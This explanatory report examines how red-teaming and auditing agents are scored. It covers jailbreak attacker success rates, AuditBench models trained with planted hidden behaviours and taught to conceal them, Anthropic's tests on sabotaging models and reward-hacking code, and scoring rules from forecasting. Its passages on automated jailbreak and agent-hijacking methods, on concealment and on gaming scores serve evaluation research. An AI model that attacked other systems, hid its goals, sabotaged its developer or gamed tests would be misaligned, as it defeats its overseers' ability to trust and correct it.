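Yuan and colleagues ran the evolved attackers, without further tuning, on nine large models, including proprietary ones. The success rate was 100% on GPT-5.1 and 88% on GPT-5.2, but 60% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 48% on Claude Haiku 4.5 (44% in the paper's text). The average was 88% over all nine models but 54% over the two Claude models. A developer can therefore improve an attacker's record by choosing weaker models to attack, without changing the list of requests.

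X-Teaming, a rival method, scored 68% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, higher than AgenticRed. However, Yuan and colleagues copied the rivals' figures from another paper, so differences in budgets or settings may have favored either method.

Results on weak models may be poor evidence of how an attacker would do on strong ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, helped analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants hijacked all 13 models at least once. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. AgenticRed's attackers probably transfer better than single attacks do, because they can test and revise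 their attacks on each new model.

When Yuan and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with DeepSeek-R1 as the designer, AgenticRed could no longer produce an attacker of the same quality. Progress also stopped after the second generation when they removed the better of the two human-designed methods from the starting archive. The 96% result therefore depends on the combination of GPT-5, the starting archive and the search method, and a track record should name all three.

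It can be hard to tell how much of an attack success rate is due to the attacker and how much to the target. Kang and colleagues report that their best set-up succeeded in 43.5% of direct attacks on agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 86% of those on agents running GPT-5.1. In each case the attacker ran on the same model as its target, so Gemini's lower rate may mean that it was harder to attack, worse at attacking, or both.

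### Why rewarding success alone produces repetition

An attacker's expected success rate is the average success rate of its attack styles, weighted by how often it uses each one. This rate is highest when the attacker uses only its most successful style. If one style works 90% of the time and another 89%, training on success alone favors dropping the second, even if it exposes a different weakness.

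Real training is messier than this, but Tava's attackers narrowed similarly when they were rewarded only for success. A benchmark can hide this repetition, because an attacker that uses one trick on 400 requests may score 400 successes. The organisers of DARPA's challenge, by contrast, tried to count each underlying flaw only once.

Yuan and colleagues saw a similar narrowing in GPT-5's designs. Over ten generations of programs for attacking Llama 2, two kinds of technique appeared every time and a third appeared eight times. The researchers think this happens because GPT-5 has learned from published jailbreak research and keeps returning to the same ideas. A high success rate on the list does not reveal that the search has stopped exploring.

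Researchers have tried to counter this by rewarding variety, as OpenAI did in a 2024 method for generating diverse attacks. In a separate experiment, Yuan and colleagues replaced the success rate with a novelty score. They converted each successful attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured its average distance from the most similar earlier successes. A program's score was the average of these distances across its successful attacks. The successful attacks became steadily more spread out over the generations.

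Like precision, this score can rank a program with few successes above one with many. It is an average over successes, so a program with one very unusual success can beat a program with 50 moderately unusual ones. Adding up the novelty instead would credit the larger number of discoveries, but it could also reward an attacker for submitting many trivial variations. Distance in meaning is also an imperfect measure of whether an attack reveals a new weakness, because two attacks can look very different and exploit the same flaw, or look alike and exploit different ones.

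The size of the reward matters too. *Scoring*, the rules of one public attack competition on Kaggle, gives 16 points for each violation of the most severe type but only 2 for each distinct category of result. An attacker therefore gains far more from repeating a severe attack than from finding a new kind of mild one.

### Frozen methods and a single try

*Agent Hacks Agents* describes a stricter test. Its system, AHA, searches for general explanations of why an agent fails, such as the agent accepting a claim of ownership without checking it, and keeps only those that repeated tests support. When the search ends, the researchers freeze the collection. AHA then gets one try at each held-out task, with no feedback. It can choose which explanation to apply, but it must attempt every task, and failures count against it.

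The researchers tested AHA on two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each running three models. The tasks came from three benchmarks: AgentHazard (90 held-out tasks), AgentDyn (56) and DTap (98). AHA's average success rate was 47.0%, compared with 32.8% for the best of five rival search methods. Like AHA, the rivals had to freeze what they had learned and got one try per task. AHA needed fewer attempts during its search than any of them. The paper publishes those counts, which matter because a single try at the end can follow hundreds of earlier ones.

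The search results alone understated the value of the full system's critic, a model that reviews the explanations and looks for ones that exploit the scoring. On AgentHazard, with one model running in Claude Code, removing the critic lowered the success rate during the search only from 74.0% to 72.5%. After freezing, removing it lowered the success rate on held-out tasks by 17.8 points.

The held-out test did not make the headline comparison fair, however. AHA ran its search on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, while most of its rivals used Qwen-3.7-Max. The researchers therefore repeated part of the experiment with AHA on Qwen too, attacking DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code:

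| Benchmark | AHA with Claude Opus 4.8 | AHA with Qwen | Best rival with Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard | 86% | 70% | 70% |
| AgentDyn | 38% | 34% | 23% |
| DTap | 59% | 53% | 52% |

AHA's lead disappears on AgentHazard and shrinks to one task out of 98 on DTap. On AgentDyn, it still succeeds on six more of the 56 tasks than the best rival. Much of the original lead therefore came from the stronger model, at least against this target.

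The researchers also replayed the attacks that the benchmarks' creators had published, without any search. Averaged over the same settings, these attacks succeeded 37.0% of the time, more often than any of the five rival search methods, and on DTap they slightly outperformed AHA. They may have had an advantage because the creators wrote them for those tasks. Even so, AHA's lead over the replayed attacks is 10 points, while its lead over the best rival search method is 14. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise concluded from repeating plain requests that a weak baseline makes a new attack look better.

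Held-out tasks from one benchmark still resemble the tasks used in the search, so the researchers also tested the explanations on other benchmarks and models. Explanations found on DTap worked on 54% of AgentHazard tasks but only 8% of AgentDyn tasks. Explanations moved to a new model achieved, on average, 88% of the success rate of explanations found on that model, although for one pair of models the rate dropped from 71% to 43%. These transfer results are more relevant than the 47% to a buyer whose system looks nothing like the benchmark.

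Success rates from the same benchmark may not be comparable, even when each study is careful. Kang and colleagues report a 63.2% success rate on DTap with an attacker that could revise a failed attack and try again, while AHA averaged 42%. The two studies also used different target models and kinds of simulated application that only partly overlapped, so readers can't tell from these rates which attacker is better.

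## Critics and auditing agents tested on planted flaws

When an attack on a jailbreak benchmark fails, the attacker may be weak, or the request may never work on that model. Evaluators can remove this doubt by planting flaws in the target, as the organisers of DARPA's challenge did. They then know there was something to find, so an agent that stays silent to protect its precision loses recall.

### How evaluators plant flaws and match findings to them

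Evaluators start with a sound target, such as a working program or a language model that behaves normally. They add a flaw and write a description of it, which becomes the answer key. Then they check that the flaw is really there. If a model that was meant to flatter users hardly ever does, it would be unfair to score an agent's failure to report flattery as a miss.

Some planted flaws don't show clearly in a model's behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened 13 of the smaller models from AuditBench, a public collection of language models with planted behaviours. Only 7 showed their behaviour clearly enough to meet a preregistered criterion.

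Evaluators also have to decide how closely a finding must match the answer key and how much to tell the agent beforehand, since both affect recall. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), an auditing agent succeeded only if its final report named the exact preference planted in a model, such as a preference for owls. Reporting only that the model seemed biased counted as a failure. But the researchers had told the agent to look for a biased preference, which made the search easier.

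As with Ethiack's answer keys, a finding that matches no planted flaw may still be real, so some evaluators add clean controls to expose false reports. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's own audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. The result is encouraging, but the test was small and fairly easy. Picking three of the five models at random would give the same result one time in ten, and the saboteurs had no training in concealment.

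### CriticGPT and the paid reviewers

In 2024 OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model, to review code written by ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives several reasons for testing it on planted bugs. People can struggle to check a critic's obscure claims and to notice an important problem the critic missed. People also agreed more about which critique was better when they had a description of a known bug.

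Contractors edited ChatGPT's answers to insert subtle bugs and explained each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. In one example, the altered code creates several references to the same list instead of several separate lists, so changing one changes them all.

The contractors could run a language-model critic on the altered code, and OpenAI asked them to keep a bug only if the critic missed it at least once in three tries. If the critic catches a bug with probability c on each independent try, the bug passes this filter with probability 1 − c³. A bug that the critic catches half the time has an 88% chance of passing, while one that it catches 99% of the time has only a 3% chance. OpenAI did not enforce the filter strictly, but the filter made the bugs noticeably subtler.

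Other contractors then reviewed the code without help. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per example. Contractors read the description of each planted bug and rated how clearly each critique pointed it out, without knowing who had written the critique.

CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than ordinary ChatGPT did, and both caught many more than the paid reviewers. The filter removed bugs that a language model would easily catch, so it probably understated the models' lead over people. It may also have biased the comparison between the two models, since contractors used ChatGPT to filter many of the bugs.

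McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did poorly mainly because they made fewer comments. They rank missing knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library, second and the difficulty of the bugs third. The reviewers also invented far fewer problems than the models did, so part of the difference in recall may come from how readily each group reports a problem.

### One critic at several settings

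OpenAI could control how readily CriticGPT spoke up. A critique consists of passages quoted from the code, each followed by a comment. For each piece of code, a search procedure drew 28 samples, forced the model to quote passages, and picked the critique with the highest total:

total = predicted rating + length bonus × number of quoted passages

The predicted rating comes from a second model, trained to estimate how people would rank critiques. Suppose a critique with two passages is rated 3.0 and one with five is rated 2.4. A length bonus of 0.1 per passage puts the shorter critique ahead, 3.2 to 2.9, but a bonus of 0.3 puts the longer one ahead, 3.9 to 3.6.

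McAleese and colleagues tried four values of the bonus. Higher values produced more complete criticism, but also more invented problems and nitpicking. They compare this to the tradeoff between recall and precision, and say they don't know which balance is best for training ChatGPT.

The effect on a track record can be large. Here are invented figures for one critic that reviews 100 programs, each with one planted bug and no others:

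| Setting | Reports | Bugs found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report only near-certain bugs | 40 | 36 | 90% | 36% |
| One report per program | 100 | 65 | 65% | 65% |
| Four reports per program | 400 | 88 | 22% | 88% |

A developer can truthfully advertise this critic as 90% precise or as finding 88% of bugs. Its precision depends as much on the setting as on the model. To compare two critics, an evaluator needs their recall at the same precision or, better, results for each at several settings.

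Comparing critics on both precision and recall can reveal real improvements, because changing how much a critic reports normally raises one at the expense of the other. Even without the search, CriticGPT had higher precision and higher recall than a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI trained with a similar amount of computation, including on natural bugs. People working with CriticGPT also achieved a better combination of completeness and accuracy than the model could reach alone at any setting.

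### Anthropic's auditing agents

A flaw in a language model can appear only in certain conversations, whereas a bug in a short program usually sits in a few lines of code. An auditor therefore has to work out which conversations to hold with the model. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes three agents for this work, all tested on models with planted behaviours.

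The investigator agent had to find a model's secret goal, in a game that Anthropic had earlier given to human teams. It could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. Working alone, it found the goal in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and had an outer agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. If the runs were independent and any success counted, four runs would reach 43%. Combining findings is harder because the outer agent has no answer key and must recognise the right idea among the wrong ones.

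The second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names. In 88% of runs, its test could distinguish a model with the behaviour from one without it. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, Anthropic ran the agent five times on each of ten models. The agent had trouble with subtle behaviours, such as self-promotion and deliberately poor research work. It also had trouble with a model that cheated on programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests, because that behaviour is hard to provoke.

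The third agent, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Anthropic notes that it did so by producing many suspicious transcripts that a person then had to read, and the 70% recall does not account for that work.

### AuditBench and the behaviours that agents missed

Ten planted behaviours are too few to show which kinds of flaw an agent tends to miss. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model to conceal it.

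The researchers planted the behaviour in half of the models with 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and in the other half with 40,000 documents that describe it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that after this training, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%. The concealment training sharply reduced confessions, especially a stronger version that also used the confessions as examples of what to avoid.

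The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. After writing 25,000 tokens (short pieces of text), it had to name ten possible hidden behaviours. A run succeeded if a classifier judged that any of the ten matched the planted one. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools, including these:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
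| None | 35.5% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| A helper that supplies the opening words of many answers | 51.6% |
| A helper that has the model write many user messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that has the model continue many plain texts | 58.0% |

Without the helper, each of the last three techniques did no better than chat, partly because the agent rarely used them well. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the plain-text technique, the agent never tried it.

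The averages combine very different targets. Over all sets of tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models trained on conversations and given the stronger concealment training, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An evaluator who used only the first kind of model would get a higher success rate and might recommend tools that hardly help on the second.

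Chat reliably exposed flattery, self-promotion and attempts to create an emotional bond, because the models showed these in ordinary answers. It often missed a bias towards Russia's interests, hidden messages in synthetic data, and a habit of giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The agent could expose that habit when the helper had the model write user messages. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, so the agent posed as one and noticed the change in tone.

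Extra evidence did not always help. With chat alone, the agent identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it did so in only 37 when it also had Petri's summaries, because it relied on them too heavily. In another case, the summaries directly described a model growing more and more excited during a conversation, but agents misread this as sycophancy.

The scoring is also generous, because an agent that names one correct behaviour and nine wrong ones gets full credit, even though an owner would have nine false leads to investigate. AuditBench therefore measures something close to recall within ten guesses and doesn't measure precision. Pooling all 16 runs would be even more generous, since it would allow up to 160 guesses.

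### Are planted flaws easier than natural ones?

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, or different in kind. If so, high recall on planted flaws could make real systems seem safer than they are.

In OpenAI's study, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, but 63% of the time on natural ones. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that planted bugs inflate the model's results, because the two sets differed in other ways. The planted bugs were harder for people to spot and more serious on average, and a person had already reported all the natural bugs, which gave human reviewers an advantage on that set. Any collection of known natural flaws has a similar bias, since it omits the flaws that nobody has found.

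McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, mostly unrelated to code, that one person had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique at hand, and in 24% of cases lowered the rating substantially. Second reviewers without a critique gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of the answers rated flawless. CriticGPT can therefore find flaws that nobody planted. But the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT criticised, so the two percentages can't be used to compare it fairly with a human reviewer.

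Training a language model to do one odd thing can leave traces throughout it, which is a problem for tests that use planted behaviours. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 such models and found that their internal activity could reveal the subject of the training. An auditor able to compare the model with the original could exploit these traces, which may be much fainter in a model that developed an unwanted behaviour during ordinary training.

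Training that plants a flaw can also damage the model, which can make the flaw harder for some tools to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes models trained to answer only yes or no while following a hidden rule about which car to buy. When an auditor asked one of them to explain its decision, it gave no reason. In a separate group of 19 models with harmless quirks, a tool that reads a model's intermediate predictions worked better on models that had kept more of their general ability.

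*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that a tool's success depends strongly on how researchers trained the quirk into the model, even when models show the same quirk equally often. So evaluators can't correct for artificial flaws by subtracting a fixed number of points. The direction of the error depends on the training method and the tools the agent uses.

It is harder to test whether planted flaws resemble the ones people fear most. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that training a model to lie more often may teach it only simple, almost reflexive lies rather than the planned deception that auditors worry about. An agent that catches all of these simple lies could still miss planned deception.

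Kane and colleagues offer the best evidence that a method can work on both planted and natural behaviours. They briefly train a model on examples of a suspected behaviour, letting only a small part of the trainable parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour learns it more readily. This distinguished the seven AuditBench models from the original model without the planted behaviours. It also detected an unplanted behaviour in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes falsely claims to have run code. Training 5% of the trainable parameters produced this behaviour at 64% of the level reached with full training. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which an earlier large search had not found in the model. However, the auditor has to suspect the behaviour first, and other researchers had already discovered Qwen's false claims.

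### Tuning an agent to the planted family

A developer who knows which flaws evaluators tend to plant can prepare an agent for them. AuditBench has 14 behaviours and allows ten guesses. An agent that never spoke to the target and always listed the same ten behaviours would be right on 40 of the 56 models, a success rate of 71%, while the best set of tools reached 58%. Even a prompt that tells the agent to look for flattery and secret loyalties would inflate its score in the same way, though by less.

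Sheshadri and colleagues tried to limit this by developing their tools on 12 of the models, which covered six behaviours, but their results still include those 12. One of the 12 is among their two showcase examples, a model opposed to AI regulation, where a tool for reading internal activity raised success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. The other showcase example, the model that favours Anthropic's researchers, was not among the 12, so it is better evidence that the tools work on unfamiliar behaviours. The problem is more serious for Anthropic's investigator agent, which Anthropic developed and tested on the same game.

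CriticGPT was trained mostly on the same kind of bugs used to test it, and versions trained without them did much worse. Developers have good reason to train agents on planted flaws, but an agent's record on kinds of flaws it has trained on will tend to overstate its ability.

Evaluators can plant new kinds of flaw after the developer has frozen the agent. New examples of an old kind are not enough, because an agent that has learned to check for hidden loyalties will also find a loyalty to a different country. It also matters who plants the flaws. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) used Claude models to corrupt claims in research reports and GPT-5.6 to look for the corrupted claims, so that no model was searching for flaws planted by its own family. A language model can produce new flaws easily, but they may share a style that an agent learns to recognise.

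OpenAI tested for such telltale signs by training models to guess whether somebody had tampered with a piece of code. Small models did poorly, but accuracy rose steadily with model size. A planted set that passed this test in 2024 might therefore fail with a current model, so evaluators should repeat the test with a model at least as capable as the agent they are evaluating.

Hiding flaws adversarially, as OpenAI's contractors did, makes the test harder but can distort a ranking. Suppose agents A and B each find 50 of 100 planted flaws, and which flaws A finds is unrelated to which B finds. If the evaluators keep only the 50 flaws that A missed, A will probably score close to zero and B about 50%, so B looks far better although the two are equally good. The evaluators should therefore leave the agent used for filtering out of the ranking, or filter with several agents. They should also keep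 some unfiltered flaws, because recall on a set chosen for difficulty will understate how many ordinary flaws an agent finds.

New sets of planted flaws also bring new mistakes. In the data for AuditBench's stronger concealment training, about 11% of the examples contained a user's message where the model's answer should have been. The affected models learned to invent user messages, which Sheshadri and colleagues found in 20% of the transcripts they checked. This could have helped an auditing agent, since invented user messages were one of the best sources of clues. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. An evaluator who plants new flaws for each round needs time to run the same checks before publishing scores.

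## Forecasting tournaments: scoring people who may skip questions

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for future events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. The forecasting website Metaculus publishes more questions than most people have time for, so forecasters choose among them, as XBOW's agent did with the websites on HackerOne. Someone who answers only easy questions can look more accurate than a better forecaster who answers everything. Metaculus has changed its rules several times to prevent this, and researchers have worked out mathematically which rules reward honest answers.

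### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster believes that a bill has an 80% chance of passing. If she says 80%, she scores 0.04 if it passes and 0.64 if it fails, so she expects 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Saying 70% or 90% would raise her expected score to 0.17, and saying 100% would raise it to 0.20. In general, someone who believes the probability is p and reports y expects

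expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (y − p)²

The squared term is zero only if she reports what she believes. A scoring rule like this one, where stating one's true probability gives the best expected score, is called proper. It is strictly proper if every other answer does worse. Meteorologists developed such rules in the 1950s, according to *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021).

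Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that awards points equal to the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The chance of rolling a six is about 17%, but under this rule a forecaster who says 5% averages 0.80 points per roll, while an honest one averages 0.72.

### Averages, sums and comparisons

The other term, p(1 − p), depends on the question. Even a forecaster who knows the exact probability expects a score of 0.25 on a coin flip and about 0.05 on an event that is 95% likely. If the organisers average her scores, she therefore has a good reason to skip the coin flips, even though a proper rule gives her no reason to lie about the questions she answers.

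Take 50 events that are 95% likely and 50 that are 50% likely. An expert knows these probabilities. A weaker forecaster says 85% on the likely events and skips the rest. The crowd says 85% on the likely events and 60% on the others. The table compares three ways of combining the expected scores:

| Forecaster | Average Brier score (lower is better) | Total improvement over always saying 50% | Total improvement over the crowd |
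|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, all 100 questions | 0.149 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| Expert, likely events only | 0.048 | 10.1 | 0.5 |
| Weaker forecaster, likely events only | 0.058 | 9.6 | 0 |

The average ranks the expert last, even though she answers every question. Adding up raw Brier scores would be no better, because someone who answered nothing would get the lowest, and therefore best, total. Adding up the improvement over a 50% forecast removes the reward for skipping, but the weaker forecaster still gets almost as many points as the expert, since anyone can do well on the likely events. Only the comparison with the crowd gives the expert credit for knowing more than others, and it gives her more credit for answering more questions.

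### How Metaculus scores forecasts

Metaculus uses both kinds of comparison. Its scores are based on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. This logarithmic rule is also strictly proper, and it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does.

The baseline score compares a forecast with chance. On a yes-or-no question it equals 100 × (1 + log₂ q), where q is the probability given to the actual outcome. A forecast of 50% scores 0, and a forecast of 80% scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't. Metaculus limits forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the worst possible score is −897.

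The peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else who answered the same question. It is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability she gave the actual outcome, minus 100 times the average of the others' logarithms. If she gave the actual outcome 80% and two others gave it 60% and 50%, her score is +38. The peer scores on each question add up to zero, so an easy question doesn't raise the average score.

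Metaculus averages both scores over the time a question is open, and a forecast stands until its author changes it. Suppose a question is open for five days and resolves as "yes". A forecaster who skips the first day, then says 40%, 70%, 70% and 80%, gets baseline scores of 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, an average of +27. Metaculus measures coverage as the share of the question's lifetime during which a forecast stood, here 80%. (On this site, coverage is about time as well as about which questions someone answers.)

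If a question resolves early, the remaining days count as zero. Otherwise forecasters could say nearly 100% at first and lower their forecasts later on questions that can resolve early only as "yes", such as whether humans will land on the Moon before 2030. Metaculus' *Medals FAQ* describes a related problem. A forecaster says 99% on ten five-year questions that each have an even chance of resolving as "yes" within a week, and otherwise resolve as "no" after five years. After a week, five have resolved, all as "yes", and the forecaster looks very accurate. Metaculus therefore keeps questions in the time period it assigned them to at the start. Red-teaming records need a similar precaution, because a verifier can confirm a break-in on the first day but has to wait until the deadline to record a failure.

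The treatment of skipped questions depends on the ranking:

| Ranking | Score | Effect of skipping a question |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament | Sum of peer scores, with weights that can allow for closely related questions | Adds 0 |
| Baseline Accuracy leaderboard | Sum of baseline scores | Adds 0 |
| Peer Accuracy leaderboard | Sum of peer scores divided by total coverage, which counts as at least 30 questions | Leaves the average unchanged once coverage reaches 30 |

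Metaculus adopted the minimum of 30 after two other rules failed. When it first ranked people by their average peer score, the top places went to lucky forecasters who had answered fewer than five questions. It then required at least 30 questions, and all the winners had answered between 30 and 40. Next, it added imaginary questions with a score of zero for anyone who had answered fewer than 40, to bring them up to that number, and later lowered the number to 30. A forecaster who averages +80 on three questions now gets 240 / 30 = +8, less than someone who averages +15 on sixty.

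An evaluator could treat red-teaming agents the same way. If an agent had three valid findings from three attempts, the evaluator would add imaginary attempts that scored zero to its record, so the agent would not top the list with a perfect score.

### What forecasters can still gain by choosing

The Peer Accuracy leaderboard still rewards forecasters for being selective once they have answered the minimum number of questions. Suppose a forecaster averages +20 over 40 questions and expects to score +10 on another. Her answer would be useful to Metaculus because she expects to beat the others, but it would lower her average to 19.8. In a tournament, the same answer would add 10 points to her total. Metaculus acknowledged that strategic users might skip questions for this reason. As a remedy, it considered letting forecasters decide, irrevocably and before their first forecast on a question,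 whether it would count. They could still choose easy questions, but they could no longer drop the ones that went badly. An evaluator could similarly ask the developers of a red-teaming agent to commit, before each attack, to whether it will count.

Peer scores also reward forecasters for finding weak opponents. A forecaster can look for questions where others have not updated their forecasts since important news came out. She can also copy the Community Prediction, a median of everyone's forecasts, which usually beats most of the individuals in it. Many tournaments hide that median at first to make copying harder. On the baseline leaderboard, forecasters can raise their total by answering hundreds of easy questions.

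Metaculus tournaments split their prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total score, if it is positive. Someone with 200 points gets four times as much as someone with 100, which encourages people to answer every question and to start early. But squaring also rewards risk, because an even chance of 0 or 200 points earns about twice as much prize money on average as a certain 100. Metaculus says its method is essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions, presumably because luck then has little effect on the total.

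### The penalty t/(1 − t)

Forecasters can express doubt by giving a probability near 50%, but many red-teaming agents only report a finding or stay silent. An evaluator can still decide how sure the agent should be before it reports something. Suppose a valid answer earns 1 point, silence earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. An agent whose answer has a probability p of being right expects p − (1 − p)L, which is positive when

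p > L / (1 + L)

To make the threshold equal to t, the evaluator sets L = t/(1 − t). Substituting this gives p > t.

| Threshold t | Loss for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

HackerOne's 42% threshold for unpaid programmes follows from the same formula, because a rejected report loses 5/7 as many points as an accepted one earns. DARPA's accuracy multiplier often made a submission worthwhile even when its chance of being right was below 11%. With this penalty, an organiser can choose any threshold.

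The penalty can also remove the reward for calling all 13 of DARPA's alerts valid. Ignoring the deductions for late answers, that strategy earned 8 points for its 8 right answers. With a threshold of 75%, its 5 wrong answers would have lost 3 points each, for a total of 8 − 15 = −7. With a threshold of 50%, it would still have earned 3 points, because it was right 62% of the time. A threshold discourages a blanket guess only if it is higher than the share of cases in which the guess is right.

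The idea comes from early work on machines that read printed characters. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), Chow assigned weights to the consequences of the machine's decisions, including the decision to reject a character, and minimised the expected loss. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives a rule for when to answer. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and c for a rejection, the machine should answer only when its best guess has a probability above 1 − c, which is 80% when c = 0.2. Subtracting each loss from c and dividing by c gives the scores above: 1 for a right answer, 0 for silence and −(1 − c)/c for a mistake. With t = 1 − c, the score for a mistake is −t/(1 − t).

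*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a system doesn't need the exact probability, as long as it correctly determines which side of the threshold the probability is on. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only when the probabilities are known exactly, which is impossible in practice. An agent that assigns its answers a 90% probability of being correct, but is right 70% of the time, would answer at a threshold of 80% and lose half a point per answer on average, which reveals its overconfidence but doesn't correct it.

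### Language models that guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that language models keep stating falsehoods partly because tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing never scores lower than saying "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine scored answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore beat an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure.

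The paper proposes adding a penalty of t/(1 − t) for wrong answers to existing benchmarks and stating the confidence threshold t in the instructions. (It gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.) If the threshold is secret, a cautious model wins when the penalty is high and a bold one wins when it is low, whereas a single model can do best at every stated threshold by adjusting how often it declines to answer. Evaluators can also ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model's error rate falls as the threshold rises. For a red-teaming agent, this would show whether a customer can rely on it to be more careful when asked.

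Kalai and colleagues concede that their three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete, because some mistakes are worse than others. Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does, but they consider this impractical because the harm differs between uses and users. This is more practical for a company testing its own software, which can estimate how long its staff take to dismiss a false report. A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), presents error penalties as the classic approach and public scoring rules, which Kalai and colleagues call "open rubric" evaluations, as its own addition.

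### The risk-coverage curve

A penalty scores an agent at one threshold. To score it across all thresholds, an evaluator can ask the agent how confident it is in its answer on every target, rank the answers by confidence, and work down the list. After each answer, the evaluator records the coverage and the share of answers that were wrong so far, which is called the risk. Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. NIST used an early version to compare programs that read handwritten or printed characters. One file of confidence values from each program was enough to draw its full curve of errors against rejections.

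Here are three points on the curve of an invented agent with 100 targets:

| Answers given | Right answers | Risk | Score at t = 50% | Score at t = 75% | Score at t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 most confident | 19 | 5% | 18 | 16 | 10 |
| 50 most confident | 43 | 14% | 36 | 22 | −20 |
| All 100 | 73 | 27% | 46 | −8 | −170 |

Each threshold has a different best stopping point. A single precision figure depends on the setting, as it does with CriticGPT. The curve instead shows the risk at every level of coverage, so a customer can pick the level that suits the job.

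The curve can also show that neither of two agents is better overall. For example, one may make fewer mistakes among its 20 most confident answers while the other makes fewer over all 100. But the whole curve improves if the developer removes the hard targets beforehand. Silence on a target could mean either "no flaw here" or "I couldn't tell". The agent should have to report which it means, so that a correct "no flaw" counts as an answer.

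### Gambling for first place

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty when forecasters want the highest expected score, but many want to win instead. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95% instead, she wins if the event does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Her expected Brier score gets worse, but her chance of winning is four times as high.

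This happens in real competitions. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data-science platform Kaggle to predict college basketball results. He told Kaggle that he modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games and searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

An agent in a red-teaming competition can face the same temptation under the penalty t/(1 − t). Suppose it is half a point behind the leader and has one finding left, with a 30% chance of being valid. At a threshold of 75%, reporting the finding loses 1.8 points on average, but it is the agent's only chance of winning.

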